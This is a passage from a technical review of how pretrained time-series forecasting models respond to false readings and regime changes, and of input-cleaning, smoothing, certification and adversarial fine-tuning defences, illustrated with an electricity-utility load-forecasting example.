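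The best movement is $m = pb$, which leaves an error of $p(1-p)b^2$. No model can do better if the two cases produce identical contexts. The table shows three forecasts when the two cases are equally likely.

| Forecast | Miss if data were lost | Miss if the factory closed | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW | 200 |
| 190 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW | 100 |
| 180 MW | 20 MW | 0 MW | 200 |

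TS-Fault scores only the case in which the shift is false, so a forecast of 200 would look perfect, as 180 would in a test that used only real changes. A forecast of 190 has the lowest expected squared error but is wrong in both cases. A quantile forecast can describe the situation better by placing its lower quantiles near 180 and its upper ones near 200.

### When the regime really changes

Bishi and colleagues tested frozen models on real changes of regime, where the values to be forecast come from the new regime. In three traffic datasets, they compared weekdays with weekends, busy hours with quiet ones, and one group of road sensors with another. The errors of Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 were lower in the new regime in seven of the nine comparisons. The distance between the two regimes' readings did not reliably predict the change in error. In every dataset, this distance was largest between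 busy and quiet hours, yet both models had lower errors in quiet hours, partly because those hours are easier to forecast.

Weekends in San Diego were the smallest shift in the dataset, but they raised Chronos-2's error by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%. Nearly all of the increase for Chronos-2 came on Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the context may explain this difference. The models received 512 readings, or 128 hours of data, so the context for a Saturday forecast contained no earlier Saturday, while the context for a Sunday forecast included data from the day before. A historical average that accounts for the calendar did better than both models on weekends.

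*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose governing rule changed at an unknown time. Error jumped at the change, and the models needed several new observations to recover. They closely matched the performance of Bayesian model averaging, the best strategy for that problem, which weighs every possible change date by its probability. Before the change, they were less accurate than a model given the date, because they had to allow for a change that might already be under way.

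Information from outside the series can reduce forecast error around a change of regime. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained model the dates of policy changes that affected infectious diseases in Thailand. For forecasts made shortly before a change, its error fell by about 25%. A utility could similarly give its model the dates of planned factory closures or meter replacements, if the model accepts covariates.

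### A paired test

TS-Fault could measure both abilities if each altered context came with two possible futures. The evaluator would first apply the regime change to the context alone and keep the original future $y$, as TS-Fault does now, then continue the same change through the horizon to get a second future, $y'$. The formula for $\bar{z}_t$ allows this because the new trend and cycle can extend past the end of the context. The model would make one forecast from the altered context, and the evaluator would score it against both futures.

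Let $\hat{y}$ be the forecast from the clean context and $\hat{y}'$ the forecast from the altered one. The share of the shift that the model follows is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_h (\hat{y}'_h - \hat{y}_h)(y'_h - y_h)}{\sum_h (y'_h - y_h)^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that the forecast ignored the shift, and 1 means that it followed the shift fully. Which value is better depends on whether the shift is real, so the contexts also need to contain evidence of that. For a false shift, the evaluator could remove one substation's readings from the total and supply that substation's own series, which would show a gap. For a real shift, the substation's series would show lower but otherwise normal readings. The total would drop by 20 megawatts in both versions.

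The score is $\kappa$ for the real shift minus $\kappa$ for the false one. Constant and last-value forecasts both score 0, because the first ignores both shifts and the second follows both. Only a model that uses the evidence to distinguish the shifts can score higher. Chronos-2 made little use of the upstream gauge on the Delaware River, so it may do poorly when the evidence is in another series. The evaluator should also vary the time since the shift from one hour to several days, because a model's response to a real change should grow as more readings confirm it. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that forecasts from Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto are biased towards the historical mean even on clean artificial trends and cycles, which could slow that response.

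The size of the shifts should come from the utility's records. A drop of 20 megawatts is far smaller than those that TS-Fault's mildest regime changes and cascades seem to cause. $p$ can also be estimated from the records. If nine out of ten such drops turned out to be lost data, the best forecast moves by only 2 megawatts and has an expected squared error of 36, compared with 40 for ignoring the drop and 360 for following it fully.

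## Protecting a frozen model by treating its input

If a frozen model reacts too strongly to false readings, the operator can change its input instead of its weights. The operator can check and repair readings, supply a different stretch of history, average the forecasts from several altered copies of the context, combine models, or switch to a simple forecast when the input looks wrong. All of these also affect forecasts from correct readings, so any loss of accuracy there matters too.

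### Checking and repairing readings

The simplest checks use facts about the equipment. Ten substations should send ten readings every hour, and a meter that repeats the same value for six hours is probably stuck. If the model accepts gaps, marking a rejected reading as missing is usually safer than filling it in, because filling can create a false pattern. These checks catch crude faults, but an attacker can evade them by keeping every reading within its normal range.

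Ma and colleagues built a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It splits a context into shorter ones, such as the odd- and even-numbered readings, and measures how well their forecasts correlate. A perturbation tuned to the full sequence tends to lose its effect on the parts, so the forecasts diverge. The operator chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms and uses clean data to set the alarm threshold to match. A rate of 1% means three or four false alarms a year for a daily forecast and about 88 for an hourly one.

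The detector compares the partial forecasts only with each other, so it misses errors that affect them all equally. If a badly calibrated meter adds 5 to every reading, every partial forecast rises by 5 and they agree as well as before. The detector probably wouldn't catch the utility's missing substation either, since odd and even hours show the same drop.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step for TimeGPT, TimesFM and Time-LLM. Six specialist modules each examine one group of features, and a coordinator combines their outputs. If the coordinator rejects a context, the system finds a similar clean one from the same customer and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspect readings. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and at most 14.5, within the paper's 16-millisecond limit for control messages.

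At best, the repair removed 83% of the relative squared error in the input readings. Because this error is squared, about 41% of the original deviation remained. The forecast may still barely improve if the remaining deviation is in the readings that most affect it.

### Choosing the context

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks did more damage when the context was longer, which is a reason to shorten it. But *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) shows that a shorter context can miss a cycle and produce poor forecasts. Very long contexts can also reduce accuracy. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), accuracy improved as the context grew to 480 readings, but TimesFM's error rose sharply at 1,920. That version of TimesFM had been trained on contexts of at most 512 readings.

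An operator can also leave out the most recent readings. The attacker in the utility example controls one substation's readings for the last 24 hours. If the utility ends the context a day earlier, the false readings never reach the model, whatever their size. But the model must then forecast 62 hours ahead instead of 38, and it responds a day late to every real change. The utility can measure how much accuracy this loses on past data before deciding.

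### GITCO: smoothing one patch

Pandey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GITCO*, try to find the part of the context that does most harm. They argue that a patch with a burst of volatility or a shift in level can attract too much of a model's attention and spoil the forecast, even if the rest of the context is clean. Their system sits in front of TimesFM 2.5 and divides 512 readings into 16 patches of 32. It then works in three steps:

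1. The gate decides whether to intervene at all. It is a classifier that uses features of the series, mainly the strength of its seasonality and how evenly its variation spreads across frequencies.
2. The router chooses one of three critics. It tends to send volatile series to a critic that examines shapes, and steadier ones to the other two.
3. The chosen critic scores all 16 patches. The system replaces the values in the worst one with a five-point moving average, and TimesFM forecasts from the result.

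Pandey and colleagues tested this on 53 GIFT-Eval datasets, holding out each dataset when fitting the gate and router used on it. The system intervened on 24 of them. They report an average reduction of 1.95% in the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), but their totals imply 1.08%, since the percentage reductions add up to 57.33 across the 53 datasets. The published figure seems to be the average reduction in MASE units, 1.032 divided by 53 or 0.0195, written as a percentage.

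| Version | Sum of percentage reductions | Average over 53 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Always smooth a patch | 4.41 | 0.08% |
| Gate only | 24.83 | 0.47% |
| Router only | 42.16 | 0.80% |
| Gate and router | 57.33 | 1.08% |

Always smoothing a patch gained almost nothing, because the harm to good contexts nearly cancelled the benefit to bad ones. With the router but no gate, the system achieved about three quarters of its full gain. The full system captured 89.9% of the gain available from perfect choices among the three critics, and even those choices would have reduced the error by only about 1.2%. For Chronos-2, smoothing the right patch could help on 12 to 24 datasets, but the same features could not predict which ones, and Pandey and colleagues found no usable gate.

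These gains were measured on ordinary benchmark data, without attacks, and a moving average is a weak remedy for many faults. It leaves a constant offset within a patch unchanged. In the earlier household example, a false reading of 500 kilowatt-hours raised the context's standard deviation from 10 to 41. A five-point average would spread the excess over five readings and still leave a standard deviation of about 20, whereas a five-point median would remove the spike. The gate might not act on electricity load at all, since it mostly intervenes on series without clear seasonality.

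### Averaging over copies and combining models

Averaging the forecasts from several slightly altered contexts can reduce the influence of any single reading. *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine kinds of alteration on four pretrained forecasters. Over 128 trials, Gaussian noise lowered the mean squared error of a small Chronos model by 14% on transformer data and 25% on traffic. The same noise raised a small Moirai model's error by 30% on traffic and more than quadrupled it on the transformer data. TimesFM 2.5's error changed by less than 5%. Adding values to the end of the context was far worse, raising TimesFM's error on traffic 24-fold.

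For TimesFM 2.5, the median forecast over 64 copies had errors 4%, 0.2% and 2% lower than the forecast from the unaltered context on the three datasets. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Hua and colleagues had already discarded two alterations that did badly on the same data. They also report the error of the best copy, but an operator could not identify that copy without knowing the actual outcome.

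Combining the forecasts of different models, for example by taking their median, also offers protection. Suppose three models forecast 198, 200 and 205 megawatts and an attack pushes the third down to 120. The median moves only from 200 to 198. This works because attacks seem to transfer weakly between pretrained models. It wouldn't help with the missing substation, which lowers all three forecasts, or against an attacker who optimises one perturbation for all three models.

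A fallback forecast should use data that the suspected fault could not have reached. If an attacker has had access for only a day, copying the same hours from last week is safer than copying yesterday's. The fallback's accuracy also matters for security, because an attacker can trigger alarms to force the operator to use the fallback.

### Noise injection for language models

Yin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, apply a similar idea to language models. They build on LLMTime and add noise $\epsilon_t$ to each reading before it becomes text:

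$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2\sigma_x^2),$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the series and $\alpha$ sets the noise level. They then scale each value to an integer, put spaces between its digits and commas between time steps, and ask the frozen model to continue the text. The final forecast is the median over several noisy versions.

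Their theory defines a well-trained model as one whose weights maximise the likelihood of its training data, with negative curvature around that maximum. A lemma then states that for such a model $f$ and a target function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\bigl[f(\tilde{x}) - h(x)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\bigl[f(x) - h(x)\bigr].$$

Yin and colleagues interpret this as a proof that noise can reduce the error. But $h(x)$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving only the claim that noise does not raise the average forecast. A lower forecast is more accurate only if the original was too high. The claim also needs more support, because for small noise the change in the average forecast depends on how $f$ curves as the readings vary, while the condition for a well-trained model concerns curvature in the weights.

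More likely, noise smooths out quirks in how numbers are written, such as the change in digits between 0.499 and 0.500. Noisy copies fall on both sides of such boundaries, so their median depends less on any one string.

The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. Yin and colleagues tested nine language models on ETTh2, a dataset from electricity transformers, at five noise levels from $\alpha = 0.001$ to 0.05. Across the 45 results, the method improved forecasts by 16% on average but made them worse in three cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts improved by 63% at $\alpha = 0.005$ and worsened by 4% at 0.02. The paper's main comparisons use the best result from any noise level, but an operator could not know in advance which level that would be. On ETTh2, picking the best level for each model would raise the average improvement from 16% to about 30%.

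The average gain was also similar at every noise level, between 14% and 17%, although the largest noise was 50 times the smallest. Part of the improvement may therefore come from something other than the noise, such as variation between samples. Running the model on the unaltered context the same number of times and taking the median would test this. On six kinds of artificial series that could not have been in GPT-3.5's training data, adding noise lowered the mean absolute error by 7% to 17%.

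Yin and colleagues did not test against an attacker. The noise levels they found most reliable, 0.005 to 0.02 standard deviations, correspond to 0.05 to 0.2 kilowatt-hours for the household. An attack limited to half a standard deviation can change each reading by up to 5 kilowatt-hours, so this noise is far too small to mask the attack.

### Smoothing with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses larger noise and can come with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the model $f$ with its average over noisy copies of the context:

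$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x + e)\bigr], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Yoon and colleagues extended smoothing to probabilistic forecasting in 2022. The method usually helped DeepAR, a conventionally trained network, under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes made its forecasts slightly worse under weak ones. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extended smoothing to forecasting several series at once.

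A certificate for a forecast would state that no change to the context with a Euclidean norm of at most $R$ can move the smoothed forecast for a given hour by more than $\varepsilon$. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive the radius

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{C}\right)},$$

where $C$ is the variance of the model's output across the noisy copies. A model whose output barely changes under noise gets a large radius. A constant forecast gets an infinite one, because the certificate guarantees stability and says nothing about accuracy.

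Take the model that averages the last 100 readings, with noise of 5 kilowatt-hours and a tolerance of 1. The output variance is 0.25, so the certified radius is $5\sqrt{\log 5}$, or about 6.3. This covers a change of 6.3 to one reading or of 0.63 to each of 100. The true radius is 10. Zhang and Frank obtain a tighter bound by also estimating the gradient $G$ of the smoothed model:

$$\Delta_{\max}(R) = \sqrt{C - \sigma^2\|G\|^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2} + R\,\|G\|.$$

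Here $\Delta_{\max}(R)$ is the largest possible movement, and the certified radius is the largest $R$ that keeps it within $\varepsilon$. In the averaging example, the first term is zero and the bound gives exactly 10.

Certificates are much harder to obtain for realistic attacks. The utility's attacker can change 24 readings by 20 megawatts each, which gives a norm of about 98. With noise of 98 megawatts per reading, the first formula certifies a tolerance of 10 only if the forecasts from noisy copies have a standard deviation below 7.6. The utility could add the noise to the last 24 readings alone, since the attacker cannot change the others, but noise this large is over three times the load's standard deviation and would erase most of the information in that day. Ending the context a day earlier would reduce accuracy about as much and would protect against changes of any size.

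The newer results come from outside time series forecasting. Zhang and Frank certified a frozen model that estimates age from photographs, using 5,000 noisy copies per image. With a tolerance of six years, the average certified radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for an earlier method. Spread evenly over the 12,288 values of an image, 2.15 is a change of about 0.02 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate task, the smallest damaging perturbations an attack found averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. In 2 of 100 cases they were smaller than the radius, because estimates from a finite sample hold only with a stated confidence.

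Median smoothing, which *FS-IQA* (2025) applies to image-quality scores, gives an upper and a lower bound instead. For perturbations with a norm up to $\sigma$, the median forecast stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the forecasts from noisy copies of the clean context. *GeoCert* (2026) offers guarantees for forecasting, but builds them into the model during training. Apparently no one has published a certificate for a pretrained forecaster.

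Smoothing can help without a certificate, but the results vary with the model and with where the noise is added. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging over 20 noisy copies when predicting the paths of vehicles. On a roundabout dataset, smoothing positions lowered the error of one model, Trajectron++, from 4.99 to 1.41 metres under the mildest attack, but raised it from 0.12 to 0.34 metres when there was no attack. At these error levels, smoothing reduces the average error only if attackers alter more than about 6% of inputs. For another model, ADAPT, the same smoothing more than doubled the error with and without an attack. Adding noise to the vehicle's control inputs instead lowered ADAPT's error in both cases.

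### Defending through examples

Pretrained models for tables receive labelled rows as context and predict the labels of new rows. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues defend two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, by changing the rows in the context (*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2025). In each round, they set aside some of the rows, attack them, and put the altered rows back with their correct labels. After several rounds, the context contains many attacked rows, but the models' weights have not changed.

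On a dataset of loan applications, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%. STG, a conventional network, scored higher, with 52.6% undefended and 81.5% after adversarial training. These scores cover only rows from the class that the attacker wants to disguise, so a model that assigned every row to that class would score 100%.

The defence assumes that the attacker changes only the new rows and leaves the context clean. In forecasting, the attacker instead alters the past readings, which TabPFN-TS uses as the labelled rows in its context. The future rows contain mostly calendar features.

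The idea would carry over only to a model that accepts extra examples, as Sen and Zhou's version of TimesFM does. The operator could then supply past episodes in which a substation's data went missing, and the load that followed. From these, the model would have to learn to discount the same fault in the current context without ignoring real drops in load. The archive of episodes would also have to be out of the attacker's reach. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which retrieving examples improved resistance to altered queries but could increase vulnerability to altered examples. Nobody seems to have tested such a defence on a pretrained forecaster.

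### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence may stop existing perturbations only because the attacker did not design them for it. Several of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke worked by transforming the input. Let $T$ be the cleaning step, $D$ the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ its alarm threshold. An attacker who knows all three solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\phi(T(x+\delta)),\, y\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x+\delta) \le \tau.$$

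*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) considers attackers limited by a detector. If the defense smooths the input with a moving average, the attacker can still use gradients to search for a harmful perturbation, because gradients pass through the average. If a gate makes a yes-or-no decision, the attacker can instead run a black-box search on the whole pipeline.

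An attacker can also get past a defence that uses random steps, such as subsampling, without predicting which readings it will draw. The perturbation only needs to work on average over many draws, and a constant offset works on all of them. This weakens Ma and colleagues' argument that random subsampling resists attackers who know their detector. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how their defence works but not its settings, so it is unclear how well the defence would work if the settings leaked. *INTARG* (2026) attacks rarely, only when the model is confident, which made its attacks harder to detect than a baseline's.

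*TARO* (2026), which cleans images with a diffusion model, describes a trade-off in which weak denoising can leave the attack in place and strong denoising can remove real content.

### Testing the whole pipeline

The evaluator should fix every threshold and noise level on separate data, then measure the forecast error on clean and perturbed input, each with and without the defence. The evaluator should add perturbations before the first cleaning step. If the detector rejects a context, the evaluator should score the fallback forecast, because dropping rejected cases would make the defence look better than it is.

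The adversarial part of the evaluation needs two runs. The evaluator reuses perturbations designed for the undefended model in the first run, and searches for new ones against the complete pipeline, including the defence, in the second. If the defence works only in the first run, it depends on the attacker not knowing about it. The search can start from the settings Zhang and colleagues used on undefended models, with limits changed to match the attacker the operator expects to face.

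The test should also include real changes, because a filter can delete them. Suppose that whenever an hourly total is more than 15 megawatts below last week's value for the same hour, the utility replaces it with last week's value and keeps the replacement in its history. The table is for a model whose forecasts stay at the level of its input.

| Situation | True load | Total received | Error without filter | Error with filter |
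|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 200 MW | 200 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| A substation's data go missing | 200 MW | 180 MW | 20 MW | 0 MW |
| A factory closes, first day | 180 MW | 180 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW |
| A factory closes, a month later | 180 MW | 180 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW |

The failure in the last row is the more dangerous one, because the filter compares each new reading with values it wrote itself and so never accepts the new level. Shi and colleagues' system could have a similar problem, because after rejecting a context it adds only the repaired or fallback version to its trusted history.

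Even if nine in ten drops are lost data, the filter can do more harm than good. Without it, nine one-day outages would spoil nine days of forecasts, but with it, one factory closure would spoil 30 if staff took a month to notice and override the filter. The utility could instead check whether all ten substations reported, to tell the two cases apart on the first day. If a drop is still unexplained after this check, the filter should keep the original readings and expire after a day or two unless someone confirms the fault.

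## How adversarial training and fine-tuning differ from testing a frozen model

If treating the input isn't enough, the operator can change the model's weights. Let $\phi_0$ be the released weights and $\mathcal{S}$ the perturbation budget. A frozen test searches for the worst input and leaves the weights alone:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\phi_0}(x+\delta),\, y\bigr).$$

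Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the inputs alone and looks for weights that lower the average error on new data:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\phi}(x),\, y\bigr).$$

Adversarial training looks for weights that lower the error remaining after a worst-case search:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\phi}(x+\delta),\, y\bigr).$$

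The inner search has to run again at every training step, because the perturbation that was worst for the previous weights may be harmless after the update. Adversarial fine-tuning runs this procedure for a short time, starting from $\phi_0$. Both kinds of fine-tuning end with weights of the form $\phi_0 + \Delta\phi$, which is the notation *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) uses for any update to a pretrained model's parameters.

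The reference $y$ can also differ. Tests of a frozen model often use the clean forecast as $y$ because the outcome is unknown. Training uses past data, where the outcome is known, so the inner search can maximise the true error.

| | Frozen test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The context | The weights | The context and the weights in turn |
| Passes per context | One per search step | One per round of training | One per search step, plus one, in every round |
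| Result | A perturbation and its error | New weights | New weights |
| What the evaluator can claim | The error can reach at least this level, for these weights and this budget | The error on similar unaltered data has changed by this much | Nothing about robustness until a new test of the final weights |

A pass is one forward and one backward run through the model. Suppose the utility has 5,000 past contexts and trains on each of them ten times. Ordinary fine-tuning takes 50,000 passes, and adversarial training with a ten-step search takes 550,000. Testing the frozen model on 500 contexts with the 300 search steps that Zhang and colleagues used takes 150,000, so a thorough test can take more passes than ordinary fine-tuning. A low loss in adversarial training is weak evidence of robustness because the ten-step search used in training may miss perturbations that a 300-step search would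 find.

Adversarial training is older than pretrained forecasters. Mądry and colleagues used it on image classifiers in 2017, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* applied it to small forecasters in 2022, alongside smoothing. It can be confused with the training of generative adversarial networks, in which a forecaster competes with a second network trained to distinguish forecasts from real data. That method doesn't require altering the input. *ForecastGAN* (2025) discusses both ideas together, so it helps to check which one a paper's robustness claim is based on.

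### A model with one weight

Suppose a model forecasts the next hour's load as $w$ times the current load, with both measured in standard deviations from a fixed mean. The true relation is $y = 0.8x + e$, where $x$ has a variance of 1 and the random term $e$ has a variance of 0.36. An attacker can change $x$ by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$. This moves the forecast by up to $|w|\epsilon$, and the attacker chooses the direction that makes the miss larger, so the squared error becomes

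$$\bigl(|y - wx| + |w|\epsilon\bigr)^2.$$

If $x$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, the average over many hours is

$$s^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\epsilon|w|s + \epsilon^2w^2, \qquad s^2 = 0.36 + (0.8 - w)^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the clean mean squared error.

| Weight $w$ | Clean MSE | Worst-case MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

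Ordinary training produces a coefficient of 0.8, the true value. Adversarial training produces one close to 0.5, which lowers the worst-case error by 14% but raises the error on clean inputs by 25%. The smaller coefficient gives a lower average error only if attackers alter more than about 42% of inputs. An operator might still prefer it if one very bad forecast could cause a blackout.

The smaller weight also makes the model respond less to real changes. If a factory closes and load drops by 20 megawatts, the forecast should fall by 16 megawatts, but the adversarially trained model lowers it by only 10.

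When a forecast depends on several readings, adversarial training reduces $\sum|w_i|$, which limits how far an attacker can move the forecast. In the one-weight model, training can reduce this sum to zero, so that the forecast is always the model's fixed mean. In most pretrained forecasters, the sum can't fall below 1, because reversible instance normalisation makes a constant offset in the inputs shift the forecast by the same amount, however the network is trained.

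Training can still remove amplification. Take a forecast that continues part of the latest change:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_t + k(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

The two readings have weights of $1+k$ and $-k$, which add up to 1. An attacker can move the forecast by $(1+2k)\epsilon$, which is $3\epsilon$ when $k=1$ and $\epsilon$ when $k=0$. But when the load climbs by $b$ every hour, the forecast misses by $(1-k)b$, so setting $k=0$ removes the amplification but makes every forecast too low by $b$.

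The effect of adversarial training depends on the perturbation budget it uses. If the attacker can alter only the last 24 hourly readings, the model can learn to rely on older ones, and the most the attacker can shift the forecast can then fall below $\epsilon$. The model loses about as much accuracy this way as it would if its context ended a day earlier.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained forecasters

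The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues left adversarial training to future work, but the December 2025 revision tried it. Its abstract reports that "simple adversarial fine-tuning" is an efficient way to make models substantially more robust, even with data from other domains. The abstract doesn't give the size of the gain, the change in clean error, the length of training or the attack used afterwards. *Toward Generalizable and Trustworthy Foundation Models for Time-Series Analysis* (Zhang, 2026), the lead author's doctoral thesis, adds that transferable defences can improve robustness even in zero-shot settings, but its abstract also gives no figures.

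The result is plausible for the most fragile models. PGD raised TimesFM's normalised error on electricity data from 0.27 to about 7.6, far more than we would expect from the one-weight example. If adversarial fine-tuning halved the attacked error to 3.8 and raised the clean error to 0.30, the tuned model would have the lower average error when attackers altered more than about 0.8% of inputs. A model that barely amplifies perturbations has much less to gain from this training.

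Training on data from other domains could plausibly help too. In the example above, $k$ is a property of the model, so training on road traffic could also lower it for electricity. The model's forecasts for the utility would still be zero-shot, because it would not have trained on the utility's data. However, a sharp response to recent changes may be useful in one domain and harmful in another, so training on the wrong mixture could remove it where it is needed. Measuring the tuned model's error on unperturbed target data would show whether this had happened.

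Results for tabular models are less encouraging. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarially fine-tuning the weights of TabPFNv2 and TabICL helped much less than changing the rows in the context. They trained with a perturbation limit of 0.3 and tested at 0.5, which reasonably represents a defender who underestimates the attacker. The tasks were classification, so the finding may not apply to forecasting, but it is a reason for caution with TabPFN-TS, which is in the same family as TabPFNv2.

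Achar's edit to TimesFM 2.5 changes the weights without a training run. Achar traces which layer turns a perturbed context into a wrong forecast, then makes a rank-one change to one weight matrix in it:

$$W' = W + uv^{\top}.$$

For a hidden vector $h$, the edit changes the layer's output by $u(v^{\top}h)$. It barely affects inputs whose hidden vectors are nearly perpendicular to $v$, which fits the small side effects that Achar reports. The same edit also repaired forecasts under the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD. But an attacker with the edited weights could search for perturbations that avoid the direction $v$, and Achar doesn't say in the project's abstract whether the attacks were recomputed after the edit.

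### Does ordinary fine-tuning make a model more robust?

Operators have little reason to expect that fine-tuning for accuracy will also improve robustness, though many will fine-tune in that hope. The training objective contains no perturbations, so fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's sensitivity to them without changing the training loss much.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SIFT* that fine-tuning often raises sensitivity. A large model tuned on a simple series can fit accidental patterns, and a small change to the input can then cause a large change in the forecast. A small network trained to produce harmful perturbations changed the forecasts of a fine-tuned UniTS far more than random noise of the same size did. This shows that the tuned model is sensitive in particular directions, but showing that tuning caused the sensitivity would require the same test on UniTS before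 tuning.

Their remedy, SIFT, separates the patterns in a series by how much of its variation they account for. The strongest are usually the trend and the main cycles, and the weakest are mostly noise. The perturbation network may use only the patterns in between. Fine-tuning then adds a penalty for any difference between the forecasts from clean and perturbed inputs:

$$\|f(x) - y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\|^2.$$

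SIFT's full loss also contains a term that preserves the shape of the forecast. The perturbation network learns to attack the model before fine-tuning begins and then stays fixed, so SIFT is not adversarial training in the strict sense. The forecaster could learn to resist that network's attack but stay vulnerable to others.

The table shows how different perturbations changed the clean mean squared error compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The base errors match those of UniTS.

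| Perturbations during fine-tuning | Transformer, hourly | Transformer, 15 min | Exchange rates | Sap flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −4% | −8% | −3% | 0% |
| Adversarial, any pattern | +1% | −9% | −7% | +6% |
| Adversarial, middle patterns only | −5% | −9% | −9% | −1% |

Training on unrestricted perturbations lowered clean error on two datasets, whereas the one-weight model predicts an increase because it starts with the correct coefficient. Real fine-tuning estimates weights from limited data, and discouraging large responses can correct some of the overfitting. Clean accuracy is therefore likely to fall when the model already fits the domain well, but this isn't inevitable.

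These errors were all measured on clean inputs, so they are evidence of better forecasts but provide little evidence of resistance to attack. SIFT's perturbations also leave out trends and main cycles, which an attacker would probably want to alter. A missing substation lowers the level of the total, and this training would not teach the model to discount that drop.

According to Tang and colleagues, a tuned model may also produce flat forecasts near the mean when the new data differ a lot from the pretraining data. Such forecasts change little when the input changes, so a robustness ratio would improve as the model got worse. An evaluator should check that peaks in the forecasts from clean inputs are still as high as they were before tuning.

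The tuning method can matter more than the data. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. On solar power, Tang and colleagues measured an error of 1.87 for UniTS tuned with LoRA and 0.19 with all its weights tuned, and the gap was about as large for Moirai and Sundial. AdaLoRA, a variant that distributes the extra parameters differently, reached 0.31 on UniTS, so the LoRA figure looks like a failed training run. *Lost in the Non-Convex Loss Landscape* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) offers a more general explanation for poor results, that the loss surface of large pretrained models can be badly conditioned and hard to train on directly.

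### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can improve a model on one kind of series and make it worse on another. Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on the artificial series where it had failed. Training on exponential growth reduced its percentage error on such series by more than 50%, so the model's normalisation did not prevent it from learning the pattern. Training on covariates that revealed the target's future reduced the error by 17%. When they trained on all 28 types of series together, the model improved on some patterns at the expense of others, with a median improvement under 5%, and still made little use of the covariates.

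Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, though they allow that longer or different training might help. If the utility fine-tunes the model on a year without a factory closure, the model could become worse at adjusting its forecasts to one, and a test on ordinary days would not reveal the problem.

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on one dataset after another. They used four artificial tasks built from sine waves and, separately, four daily energy series from France: residential consumption, solar output, a single household and wind output. Each model received 256 readings and predicted 128. The small model without pretraining was SAMformer, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The table gives the root mean squared error on the first task of each sequence, in standard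 deviations of the context.

| Model | Sine waves, just after tuning | After three more tasks | With replay | Residential, just after tuning | After three more tasks | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1.82 | 2.47 | 1.65 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.12 | 2.55 | 0.25 | 1.83 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| Chronos-small | 0.13 | 1.57 | 0.23 | 1.87 | 2.82 | 1.79 |
| SAMformer | 0.45 | 2.04 | 0.67 | 1.66 | 2.69 | 1.75 |

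Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The comparison starts after the first round of tuning, so the table alone can't show whether the models ended up worse than their released versions. On the second sine-wave task, Chronos-2's error was 0.50 before it trained on that task, 0.03 or less just afterwards, and 1.89 at the end of the sequence, which suggests that the damage can go beyond losing what tuning had added.

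Karaouli and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less. That holds for TimesFM, but Chronos-2 forgot more than the smaller Chronos model on the sine waves and less on the energy data. The sine-wave tasks were designed to provoke forgetting. A utility would probably see something closer to the results on the energy data, where errors on residential consumption rose by about a third for TimesFM and Chronos-2.

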